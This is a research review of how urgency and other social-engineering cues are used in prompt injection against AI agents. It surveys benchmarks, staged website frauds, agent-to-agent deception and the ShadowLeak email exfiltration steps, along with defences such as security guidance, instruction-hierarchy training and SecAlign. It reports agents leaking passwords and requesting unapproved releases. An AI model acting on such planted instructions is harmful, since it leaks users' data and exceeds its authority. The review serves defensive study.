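Most standard benchmarks are little help in studying urgency because their attacks rarely use it, or use it in ways that researchers have not counted separately. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 attack templates (the reusable text around an attacker's specific request) from 13 benchmarks by how each attack tries to influence the model. They also labelled 4,000 templates from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and revised their messages in response to its defences.

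| Source | Templates labelled | Share with any social engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 0% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 0% |
| PIArena | 495 | 40% |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 64% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 82% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 89% |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 29% |
| LLMail-Inject competition | 4,000 | 67% |

Social engineering includes deadlines and threats, as well as claims of authority, pretexts, emotional appeals, social proof and arguments. A benchmark with a high percentage may therefore contain very few urgency cues, though one with 0% contains none. For example, AgentDojo's 89% mostly reflects messages that pose as the user, not deadlines.

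Agent Security Bench shows why emphasis and urgency need separate labels. A clustering method sorted its templates into three groups, and emphasis is one of the dominant techniques in all three, but none of the templates uses social engineering. A model could do well on this benchmark by ignoring labels of importance and still be vulnerable to a false deadline. The distinction seems workable in practice, because when Damianakis labelled 300 templates by hand to check a language model's labels, neither labelled as emphasis what the other labelled as urgency.

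The omission may affect how secure a model appears. In Han and colleagues' main comparison, InjecAgent's own attacks succeeded 40.8% of the time, while injections with persuasive wording and a detail from the conversation succeeded 87.3% of the time. In AgentDojo, whose attacks already include impersonation, the rise was smaller, from 20.3% to 33.8%. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so impersonation may not explain the smaller rise. But a low success rate for attacks without persuasion does not guarantee a low rate for attacks that use it.

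LLMail-Inject suggests that people who can adapt their attacks turn to social engineering more often than benchmark designers do. After correcting for labelling errors, Damianakis and Psounis estimated that 59% of the competition's templates used social engineering, compared with 27.5% of the benchmarks' templates. The competition's attackers also used obfuscation, such as encoding or rewording the instruction, far more often than benchmark designers did.

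The popularity of a technique does not show that it works. Only 1.4% of the distinct messages in LLMail-Inject achieved their objective, and Damianakis and Psounis sampled from an early part of the competition in which messages that triggered the email tool were overrepresented. Attackers may have used social engineering because it was easy to write or familiar from phishing. Even if urgent messages succeeded more often, urgency might not be the cause, since skilled attackers could have been more likely to use it. To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would need to add one to a random half of otherwise identical messages.

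## How is urgency used in staged fraud and real attacks against agents?

In the attacks closest to real fraud, urgency is one element of a longer deception that may also include real help, official-looking rules or an earlier agreement. Removing an invented deadline from one staged fraud made it much less successful, but so did removing any other element, and no study has tested a deadline alone in such a setting. A 2025 attack on ChatGPT also used a deadline, but it was a demonstration by security researchers, who reported no victims.

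### A website that helps before it cheats

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a fraud in which a website first helps an agent and then exploits it. The fraud targets coding agents, which can also run programs and operate business software. The agent receives an ordinary office task, searches the web for guidance and finds the attacker's guide. The first five pages give correct instructions, and the agent can confirm each one, for example by running a connection test. The sixth page presents an action the user never requested as the next step.

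In one scenario, the agent must settle a travel reimbursement. The sixth page contains a request to send a payment confirmation letter to an outside travel company in the name of the finance department. The letter is unnecessary, because internal approval is enough for the money to arrive the next day. The page includes four inducements to send it: an invented rule, the promise of a faster route, a warning that the advance payment will otherwise fail, and a claim that the settlement window closes at 16:00. The researchers deliberately chose deadlines and consequences that the agent could not check.

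Each of the 56 scenarios paired one of eight kinds of office work with one of seven kinds of harm, such as leaking data, running untrusted code or deleting records. The agent could always finish its task by a slower, safe route. An attack counted as a success only if the harmful action changed the records on the server, whatever the agent reported.

The fraud succeeded in 48 of the 56 scenarios (85.7%) against Codex with GPT-5.5, 38 (67.9%) against ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash, and 34 (60.7%) against QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus. The average is 71.4%, but the researchers allowed two attempts at each scenario and counted the fraud as successful if either worked. A single attempt therefore probably succeeds between 47% and 71% of the time, depending on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty.

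The five pages of real help made the attack much more successful. When the agents saw only the final page, it succeeded 25.0% of the time against Codex and 37.5% against ZCode. Adding help also raised the success rate of other researchers' injection method, from 25.0% to 55.4% against ZCode and from 23.2% to 32.1% against Codex. Xu and colleagues call this "trust-like" behaviour. The agents may instead have been continuing a routine, since they had already followed the same guide five times. Either explanation would fit the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues, in which making an easier request first raised compliance more than any other tactic.

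To find out what each part of the final page contributed, the researchers removed one element at a time.

| Element removed | Success against Codex | Success against ZCode | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 67.9% | |
| Invented rule | 12.5% | 41.0% | 50 |
| Threatened loss | 18.0% | 43.0% | 46 |
| Deadline | 21.0% | 48.0% | 42 |
| Official branding | 29.0% | 43.0% | 41 |
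| Faster route | 27.0% | 54.0% | 36 |

Removing the deadline cut the attack's success rate by about three quarters against Codex and by just under a third against ZCode. The ranking of the elements by effect is less informative because the differences can be small. Against ZCode, for example, removing the threatened loss prevented only about three more successes than removing the deadline did.

The elements also seem to depend on one another. If each had contributed separately, the five drops for Codex could total at most 85.7 points, but they total 321. Perhaps Codex complied only when everything on the page fitted together, so any gap made the request look suspicious. The deadline and the threatened loss also overlap, because in the reimbursement scenario the loss comes from missing the deadline.

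This result differs from Log-To-Leak, the attack through tool descriptions, where pressure added only 9 points to text that already had a justification and a trigger. So a deadline can still matter when the story is already convincing. But this experiment did not test a deadline without the other inducements, so it shows only what a deadline adds to an elaborate fraud.

The paper's breakdown of results by type of harm is unreliable because it contradicts itself. It reports that all three agents sent the unauthorised outside message in every scenario of that kind, but also that ZCode resisted nearly all of them.

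These tests used fictional companies on a closed network, so nobody lost anything. The researchers also put harmless versions of their guides on the public web, with a sixth page of real help in place of the fraudulent request. ZCode found the right guide in 46 of 56 searches and followed it in 43. An agent can therefore find an unknown website through an ordinary search engine, but this test does not show that it would have obeyed a fraudulent request there.

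### One agent deceiving another

An attacker can also use an earlier agreement against an agent. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) studied an agent that agrees to prepare a short factual brief and have it checked. A second agent with a deceptive goal then proposes releasing the brief outside the organisation, which the user has not approved. In half of the cases, the second agent adds that the earlier agreement supports the release. In the other half, it invites the first agent to review the proposal on its merits.

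The recipient requested the unauthorised release in 26 of 60 cases (43.3%) without the appeal to the agreement and in 58 of 60 (96.7%) with it. In both conditions, the agent's factual conclusions were correct and well supported, so its mistake was about whether the release was permitted.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the appeal, because an invitation to judge a proposal on its merits may itself make the recipient more careful. The recipient requested the release in all 60 cases where there was no earlier agreement, which also suggests that the effect is exaggerated. This model seems to have been inclined to request the release anyway, and the appeal may have removed a restraint instead of adding pressure. Boots cautions that the condition without an agreement differed in other ways.

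A claim of authority made no measurable difference. With or without it, the recipient never marked an unsupported fact as verified and always requested the unapproved action, so the tests could not have shown an effect. All the agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with its reasoning mode turned off, so larger models may behave differently.

The study supports the idea that earlier cooperation can make a later request more effective, but it did not test urgency, so it does not show whether a deadline would increase that effect. No harm resulted, because the work was simulated and a separate permission check blocked every unauthorised request.

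### Customers who manipulate support agents

OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer-service worker, whom customers seeking a refund may mislead or even threaten. Here the manipulator is the user, so the attack is a direct injection. The agent cannot dismiss the message as untrusted content, because it is supposed to help the person who wrote it.

In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages in the voice of customers seeking things they were not entitled to, such as free upgrades or other people's records. The messages cover ten kinds of business and five techniques. Two language models judged the replies of five support agents.

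The type of business made the largest difference. The attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support and 28% against a hotel front desk, but only about 2% against a second-hand marketplace. Adjusted for the type of business and the judge, attack success rates ranged from 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces worked most often (26.2%), and commands to ignore the rules worked least often (10.2%).

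Urgency is not one of the five techniques. Zhang describes one of them as adding "high-pressure" endings to a request, but the published examples contain nonsense strings and links, with no deadline or threatened loss. The success rates also don't measure completed fraud, because the agents had no tools, gave only one reply, and could fail the test just by promising to do what the customer asked. Each type of business had only ten messages, so a few unusually persuasive ones could explain the high rate for airlines.

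Support agents did much better in a test that gave them tools and a clear rule. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated customers asked an agent to change the email address on an account. The rule allowed this only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Customers without this confirmation claimed authority, cited sources, said others agreed with them, or kept repeating the request.

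Five of the seven models never made the change in 960 such conversations each, and they still helped at least 98% of the verified customers. Ministral 3B, the smallest model, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, 45 of them after a claim of authority. The results may differ from Zhang's because the system message specified exactly whom the agent should believe. A supplier's email about new bank details usually comes with no confirmation that the sender should be believed.

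Basta and colleagues did not test deadlines either, but they did test more forceful wording in a separate experiment, where users pressed the models to change their answers to exam questions. Stronger wording made only one of the seven models more likely to give in, and it made the two GPT-6 models less likely to.

*Context2Agent Bench* (2026) simulates 14 behaviours, one of which is customers stressing urgent deadlines. These customers have ordinary problems and are not trying to cheat the company. Such cases also matter, because an agent that treated every deadline as a sign of fraud would fail people with real emergencies.

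### Countdown timers and low-stock notices

Online shops pressure every visitor with countdown timers and notices that only a few items are left. These are dark patterns, interface designs that steer users towards choices they did not intend to make. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Koh and Seah in which deceptive timers and low-stock messages increased purchases, especially among older shoppers.

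A countdown differs from most prompt injections because it contains no instruction. An agent with a rule against taking orders from web pages therefore still has to decide how to respond to it. If the offer really ends in ten minutes, the agent may serve its user best by buying now.

In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) tested how often such designs change what an agent does. They generated 600 web tasks, such as buying flowers, each with a dark pattern that pushed the agent towards an outcome its user would not want. Six agents each attempted every task ten times, and people attempted the tasks too. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, no agent ended up with the unwanted outcome. The table gives the share of attempts in which the pattern worked, with a simple average for the six agents.

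| Dark pattern | What the website does | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes the user's preferred choice harder | 94% | 44% |
| Social proof | Claims that other people are buying or approve | 86% | 18% |
| Sneaking | Adds costs or products without asking | 70% | 55% |
| Urgency | Shows a countdown, low stock or a limited-time offer | 69% | 23% |
| Forced action | Demands an unwanted step, such as opening an account | 62% | 34% |
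| Misdirection | Hides alternatives behind layout or confusing wording | 55% | 23% |

Urgency worked about three times as often on agents as on people, although two other patterns were clearly more effective on agents. Its success rate ranged from 50.0% for agents based on Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 to 87.5% for one based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cuvin and colleagues grouped urgency with scarcity, so their results do not show whether a countdown works better than a low-stock notice.

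The comparison with people may be somewhat unfair to the agents because the researchers tested each task on an agent and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. They limited this to one round to avoid tailoring the patterns too closely to agents' weaknesses. On 100 tasks from real websites, the patterns still worked 55% to 71% of the time on agents and 33% on people, but only four of those tasks involved urgency.

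SusBench found much less difference between agents and people. Guo and colleagues added dark patterns to 55 live shopping and service websites and compared five agents with 29 people. Both groups fell for preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information more than half the time, and avoided fake social proof more than 85% of the time. But in DECEPTICON, social proof was one of the most effective patterns against agents, so the same type of pattern can evidently have very different effects depending on how researchers build it. SusBench has no urgency category, so DECEPTICON's large gap on urgency still needs confirmation.

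It is unclear whether more capable models resist this pressure better. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models, and models that reason for longer, are more susceptible to dark patterns, but their comparison of complete agents only weakly supports this. On urgency, GPT-5 did worse than the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both differences were about 6 points and within the margin of error. Across all the patterns, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o.

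Two other studies suggest that greater ability does not guarantee resistance. The long-con fraud succeeded in 25.0% of scenarios when ZCode ran on GLM-5.1 and 67.9% when it ran on the newer GLM-5.3-Flash. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the newer model carrying out instructions more readily, while the older one made more checks of its own. In the exam-question experiment, Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers more often than the far smaller Ministral 3B. But the two GPT-6 models were the best at telling when the user was right, so some newer models do resist pressure well.

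### The 2025 email attack on ChatGPT

The email that OpenAI says worked 50% of the time in testing matches one in *ShadowLeak*, published by the security company Radware. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends several minutes reading sources before writing a report. If the user had connected a Gmail account, the agent would read the attacker's email along with the rest of the inbox. It would then find an employee's name and address in another message and send them to the attacker's server as part of a URL. The attacker could hide the instructions from the user with tiny or white text, and nothing on the screen revealed the leak.

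This email relied on urgency more than OpenAI's shortened version suggests, since that version contains only a single harmless deadline. The full email also sets an end-of-day deadline for all the steps, before preparations for a board meeting. It warns that the report will be deficient without the last step, which leaks the data. Radware lists urgency and negative consequences among the email's main techniques, along with false claims of authorisation and an official-looking web address. Because the warning was about the agent's own task, it could have influenced an agent that was only trying to write a complete report.

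In its account of how it developed the attack, Radware gives more credit to other changes. A direct request for the data failed, as did one that posed as a request from the user. The attack began to work when Radware named a browsing tool in the email for the agent to use, and it worked more often when Radware added an instruction to retry after errors. It became reliable only when Radware added an instruction to encode the data first, supposedly for security. The account does not mention when Radware added the deadline and the warning, so their effect is unknown.

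Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests, twice OpenAI's figure. Neither company says how many tests it ran. Radware had several versions of the email and sent OpenAI an improved one a day after its first report, so the two companies may have tested different versions.

This was a demonstration on a real product, using personal details that the testers assumed were in the inbox. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Neither company describes a criminal using the attack.

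OpenAI describes the other attacks it sees only in general terms. Most try to persuade ChatGPT to send private information from a conversation to an outsider, and most of those OpenAI knows of fail because the model refuses. OpenAI does not say how many succeed or how many use a deadline.

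## Can an agent be trained or instructed to resist urgency?

Written guidance and training can both make an agent much harder to deceive, and in tests they have helped agents far more than awareness training helps people. But attackers who could keep revising their messages have beaten most of these defences. None of the main tests scored urgent messages separately, so it is unknown how much either method helps against false deadlines.

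### Written security guidance

The simplest counterpart to an awareness course is a document that the operator adds to the agent's instructions. 1Password, which sells a password manager, tested such a document with its Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM), a benchmark described in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed* (Meller, 2026). The agent gets a simulated inbox, web browser and password vault, and a simulated user asks it to do ordinary office work. Each of the 30 scenarios hides a threat in that work, such as a link to a fake login page.

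An agent scores highest if it warns the user and refuses the dangerous action, lower if it warns but goes ahead, and lowest if it goes ahead without noticing the danger. A critical failure is an action that would leak a password, lose money or compromise a system in real life. Eight models attempted every scenario three times without guidance and three times with a 1,200-word security document.

| Model | Safety score without the document | Safety score with it |
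|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.9% | 94.8% |

Across all models and runs, the document reduced critical failures from 287 to 10. The weakest models gained the most, partly because they had the most room to improve.

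Published accounts of these results differ. Meller's introduction mentions six models and a fall in critical failures from 65 to 2, but the detailed results and Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* cover eight models. The company's video, *Security Comprehension and Awareness Measure (SCAM) Demo*, gives the lowest score as 38%, not 35%. The smaller counts may come from an earlier round with fewer models. The difference in failure counts matters little here because both pairs amount to a reduction of about 97%.

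A more serious concern is that the guidance may resemble the test too closely. 1Password's *security-awareness* document covers the trick in each of the three scenarios that the company describes in detail, although Meller points out that it does not mention the scenarios themselves. In one, a link leads to an address that begins with the employer's name but belongs to someone else, and the document explains how to read such addresses. In another, the user asks the agent to forward meeting notes that contain passwords, and the document includes a rule to check content for passwords before forwarding it. The third involves a fake shop, also at a lookalike address. SCAM therefore shows that models can apply a relevant lesson, but it is weaker evidence for Meller's claim that the guidance also works against new threats.

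The document lists urgency and artificial deadlines among its warning signs, along with unsolicited changes to a supplier's bank details. However, the published results don't score urgency separately, and 1Password labels its recorded scenarios by type of attack, such as phishing. The fake shop scenario comes closest to testing a deadline. In it, an email offered 80% off a vacuum cleaner for one day only. Without the document, Claude Sonnet 4 entered the user's card details and then remarked that the timing was good because only 23 units were left. With the document, the agent called the offer a likely scam, but it gave the web address as the reason. The improvement could therefore come from the document's advice about addresses, even if its advice about deadlines had no effect.

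SCAM also did not include agents given only a short reminder to watch for fraud. Lain and colleagues found that a warning email stopped employees from submitting passwords about as well as a lesson did, so a one-line reminder might produce some of the document's benefit. Meller does not report a false alarm rate either, so it is unclear whether agents with the document also refused harmless requests. The company has a commercial interest because it expects agents to get their passwords from products like its own. But it has published the scenarios, scoring system and results, so other researchers can check them.

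### Knowing about phishing and avoiding it

Models can often recognise phishing that they fail to avoid while carrying out a task. Meller cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 identified 99.6% of phishing websites, and 98.7% of the sites it flagged were phishing sites. Yet in the SCAM scenario with the lookalike link, Claude Opus 4.6 opened the fake login page and submitted the user's real password, and explained only afterwards that the address was a lookalike. The average score on this scenario was 13% without the security document and 100% with it.

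The difference probably comes from what the model was asked to do. A model asked whether a site is phishing is being asked to check the address, but when a user asks an agent to open a shared document, nothing prompts it to check the address before clicking. The security document tells the agent to analyse an address before visiting it, "not after", which may explain why such a short text helped so much.

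Employees who repeatedly fail phishing simulations can have a similar problem, because they know the warning signs but are too busy to look for them. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a similar way, though it was not busy in that sense. The size of the gap between knowing the warning signs and acting on them is also uncertain, because 1Password did not publish how well the same models recognised the same pages when asked. Claude Opus 4.6's late warning shows only that it had the knowledge it needed in this case.

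### Written defences against an adaptive attacker

SCAM used fixed threats that nobody revised to get around the security document. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, is a harder test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in this way. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

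Two of the defences change the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. The attacks included in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. In this search, a language model rewrites an injection, a program scores the new versions against the defended agent, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. A competition with over 500 participants also produced 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

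One successful message used the pretext that an access policy required several extra steps before the agent could continue with the user's task. Repeating the user's request gave no protection, because the message presented the attack as a way to fulfil that request. A false deadline could work the same way if it concerned the user's task.

These two defences are much simpler than 1Password's document, which includes advice on pretexts of this kind. The document might therefore work better, but it has the same basic limitation, which is that the model still has to weigh its text against the attacker's.

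### Training models to rank their sources

Developers can also train the model to respect the ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. Because the ranking does not depend on wording, a model that had learned it perfectly would not act on a planted request, however urgent, or need to judge whether its deadline was real.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. B₀ is the set of all possible responses. The sources are taken in order of rank, and Cᵢ is the set of responses that would satisfy the instructions from source i:

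Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have any response in common; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If a system message forbids changes to supplier records and an email asks the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the agent cannot follow both instructions, so it disregards the email. If there is no such rule and the user has asked only for a summary of the inbox, the agent could write the summary and also change the bank details. These two instructions do not conflict, so a rule that only resolves conflicts would allow the change. OpenAI's Model Spec closes this gap by giving tool messages no authority by default. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) likewise distinguishes mistaking untrusted content for an active instruction from letting that content override a higher-ranking one.

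Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini in repeated rounds. Each round starts with a simple rule from a high-ranking source, such as never revealing a certain PIN. A second model, without safety training, then writes a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule. It tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them based on the results until it stops or runs out of attempts. GPT-5-Mini answers the final message several times, and a short program checks whether each answer kept the rule. Training then makes answers that kept the rule more likely. Because the second model tests its drafts on GPT-5-Mini as it improves, its attacks become harder to resist over time.

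After training, the model resisted 100% of the injections in OpenAI's internal set of attacks on agents, up from 44%. On an outside benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, the share rose only from 88% to 91%. The internal attacks were fixed in advance, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the model resists attackers who adapt. In a harder test, 127 paid testers could keep revising their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they averaged more attempts per task against the trained model (52, compared with 33). These tasks resembled the training tasks, so the result may not carry over to an agent reading email.

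Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished version of GPT-5-Mini, whose weights were frozen. The attacker's success rate started low but rose gradually as it trained. Training the defender had therefore made successful attacks rarer and harder to find, but had not eliminated them.

The training also risked teaching the model a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, even when the person asking is entitled to it. The researchers therefore added harmless requests that looked forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. When they left these tasks out, the average score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%. Training against false deadlines would probably need to include real ones too, or the model might learn to distrust every deadline.

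Even good hierarchy training depends on the model knowing where text came from. Ye and colleagues found that models judge this mainly by how the text sounds, so a planted email that sounds like a manager could gain authority it should not have. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) describes another weakness, in which the software around the model puts outside content back into the conversation at a higher rank. The model can then obey the attacker while respecting the hierarchy, so retraining it would not solve the problem.

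### Training models to prefer the user's instruction

Another method shows the model pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and trains it to prefer the right one. *SecAlign* (2024) applies this to prompt injection. It takes ordinary examples of a user's instruction with some data and inserts a second instruction into the data. The right answer follows the user's instruction, and the wrong answer follows the injected one. Nobody has to label the answers by hand, because the developers know which instruction they inserted.

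SecAlign uses a standard technique called direct preference optimization, which increases this margin:

margin = log(P(right) / P₀(right)) − log(P(wrong) / P₀(wrong))

P is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and P₀ is the same probability for the original model. The margin starts at zero because the two models are identical at first. It grows as the right answer becomes more likely, or the wrong one less likely, than in the original model. For the supplier's email, the right answer would be the summary the user asked for, and the wrong one a call to change the bank details. SecAlign also puts special markers around the data and removes any copies that an attacker has included.

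According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), SecAlign reduced the success of both handwritten attacks and strong automated ones to about 0%. Meta SecAlign, its successor for agents, had an attack success rate of 2% in AgentDojo, according to its developers. Nasr and colleagues then attacked Meta SecAlign with their automated search and succeeded 96% of the time. They also beat StruQ, an earlier defence that trains a model on examples of injections, in every case they tried. Most of their successful attacks on these trained defences imitated system messages.

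The researchers attribute the failures to training on a fixed or weak set of attacks. A model can learn to resist those attacks without learning to ignore instructions in data generally, as an employee can learn to spot one fake password notice but not a fake vacation policy. In image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when it used attacks optimised against the model as it learned. Even then, it protected only against the kinds of attack used. The IH-Challenge training also optimises attacks against the model as it learns, which may be why it held up better against people who revised their attacks. The two studies used different tasks and attackers, so the 11.7% and 96% figures cannot be compared directly.

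*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends preference training to longer rankings of sources. It cites a benchmark on which open models did about half as well when instructions conflicted as when they agreed. Many models therefore still have difficulty ranking sources, even before an attacker starts adapting.

### Automated red-teaming as simulated phishing

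Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. OpenAI now does this with a model called GPT-Red, much as an employer tests staff with simulated phishing emails. GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response, and revises the prompt to reach a goal, such as getting the target model to upload private data to an outside server. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as it used for some of its largest training runs that follow the initial text-prediction stage. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as calling its earlier models "highly vulnerable" to GPT-Red's injections.

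OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its production models. In simulated phishing, an employer usually sends everyone a prepared lure, whereas GPT-Red keeps searching for attacks that work on the current model. The model's failures also lead directly to changes in its weights, while an employee who fails a phishing test can close the training page.

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability to attack through images. Training against it may therefore prepare a model less well for a deception that develops in stages, like the helpful website in the fraud Xu and colleagues describe, although a series of web pages is not quite the same as a conversation.

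### Results for recent models

The newest published results show large improvements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, says that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in tests based on GPT-Red, up from 96.23%. Failures therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about one eighteenth. An attacker can try more than once, however. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

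1 − (1 − 0.0021)ⁿ

This is about 3% for 15 attempts and 19% for 100. Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are easier to attack than others and a persistent attacker learns from failures.

OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so an outside test better shows how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used 1,810 attacks from its own collection. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan had gathered these attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so nobody had adapted them to Astra. Attacks adapted to Astra might succeed more often.

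In Anthropic's tests, resistance to prompt injection varied greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate reached 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. Later models have resisted attacks better, at least in coding. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5, had the best result until then on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

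An agent's resistance to direct injections is a poor predictor of its resistance to injections in email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and external content. None of these results separates urgent injections from others. Both companies released newer models in November, so the rates above may be out of date.

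Written guidance seems to help less as training improves. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions, with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. In SCAM, the security document raised the weakest model's score by 60 points and the strongest model's by 6. Guo and colleagues found that reminders of the hierarchy helped the original GPT-5-Mini but did little for the trained version, which did worse with some added safeguards. A security document is therefore most useful to operators of older or smaller models.

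### How the lessons compare with human training

An agent always receives its security lessons, while people often skip theirs, because a security document is in the model's input on every run and a trained lesson is in its weights. But the model may not apply what it receives. Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1Password's security document each time it got the meeting notes, and it still failed that scenario in all three runs.

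Unlike people's training, which often fades within months, a model's training lasts until its developer changes the weights. But an operator cannot assume that switching models, even to a newer one, preserves resistance. Xu and colleagues' staged fraud worked far more often on ZCode when ZCode ran on a newer model.

Both people and models can learn to recognize particular lures without learning the general principle. The rise from 2% to 96% for Meta SecAlign looks far worse than anything in the human trials, but the test was far harsher. No employer has let an attacker rewrite an email repeatedly, with feedback on every version, until a particular employee fell for it. People might do badly in such a test too.

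The greatest disadvantage of agents is that every copy of a model shares the same weaknesses. Even the most successful lure at UC San Diego Health failed on most recipients, who could have warned their colleagues. By contrast, GPT-4.1 Mini failed the same SCAM scenarios in the same way on every run. Without guidance, all eight models, from three companies, forwarded the passwords in the meeting notes every time. An attacker could subscribe to the same product as the intended victims, refine an urgent email against it in private, and send it to thousands of companies.

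The email might not work every time, because the user's request and random variation also affect the result. The shared weights also help the defender, because once a developer finds the weakness and retrains the model, every agent running the new version gets the correction, while an employer has to train each new employee separately.

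## Can filters and warning labels stop urgent injections before the agent acts?

Filters and warning labels can stop many simple injections, but they work less well against messages that read like ordinary business, such as a supplier's request for new bank details. When people read a phishing email, a clear warning prevents most mistakes, but software has to detect the phishing first. Detection is also the hard part for agents, and urgent wording is a poor clue because honest email can be urgent too.

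### Filters, warnings and reporting buttons for people

Email software checks messages for signs of phishing before employees see them. It can move a suspicious email to the spam folder, disable its links, or deliver it with a warning. Many organisations also put an "external" label on every email from outside.

Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, compared 11 anti-phishing measures at a German university hospital. They divided 7,044 email accounts at random into 12 groups and sent everyone a fake voucher offer from the hospital cafeteria. In the group with no protection, 16.5% of people entered and submitted something on the fake login page.

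| Measure | Reduction in login attempts |
|---|---|
| Warning banner, with the sender's name replaced by "untrustworthy" | 94% |
| Delivery to the spam folder | 90% |
| Plain-text warning banner | 80% |
| Disabled links | 61% |
| "External" label in three places | 58% |
| "External" banner in the email | 53% |
| Warning page after a click | 44% |
| "External" label in the sender field only | 24% (not significant) |
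| "External" label in the subject line only | 17% (not significant) |

Warnings that an email was suspicious worked much better than labels that only gave its origin. A plausible reason is that a label marking emails as external normally appears on harmless ones too, so it gives the reader less reason to stop.

Lain and colleagues found a similar benefit in their 15-month company trial. Employees who saw no warnings performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in an equally large group that saw short warnings and 893 in another that saw detailed warnings explaining why an email looked suspicious. The difference between the two kinds of warning was not significant.

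The position of a warning also matters. In *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is*, Petelka, Zou and Schaub (2019) asked 701 online workers to check whether the links in ten emails worked. Three of the emails contained a phishing link. Without a warning, people clicked 76.7% of the phishing links, partly because the task encouraged clicking. A banner above the email reduced this to 44.0%, and a warning next to the link reduced it to about 32%. The best design reduced it to 8.7% by also disabling the original link, so that people had to click the real address inside the warning to continue.

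All three experiments measured how well warnings work when the software is right. Lain and colleagues' partner company put warnings only on simulated phishing, so employees could learn that a warning always meant danger. Tolsdorf and colleagues did not track false alarms either, and they consider their results an upper bound. In daily use, filters also flag legitimate mail, and *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) warns that people who see many false alerts may start to ignore them.

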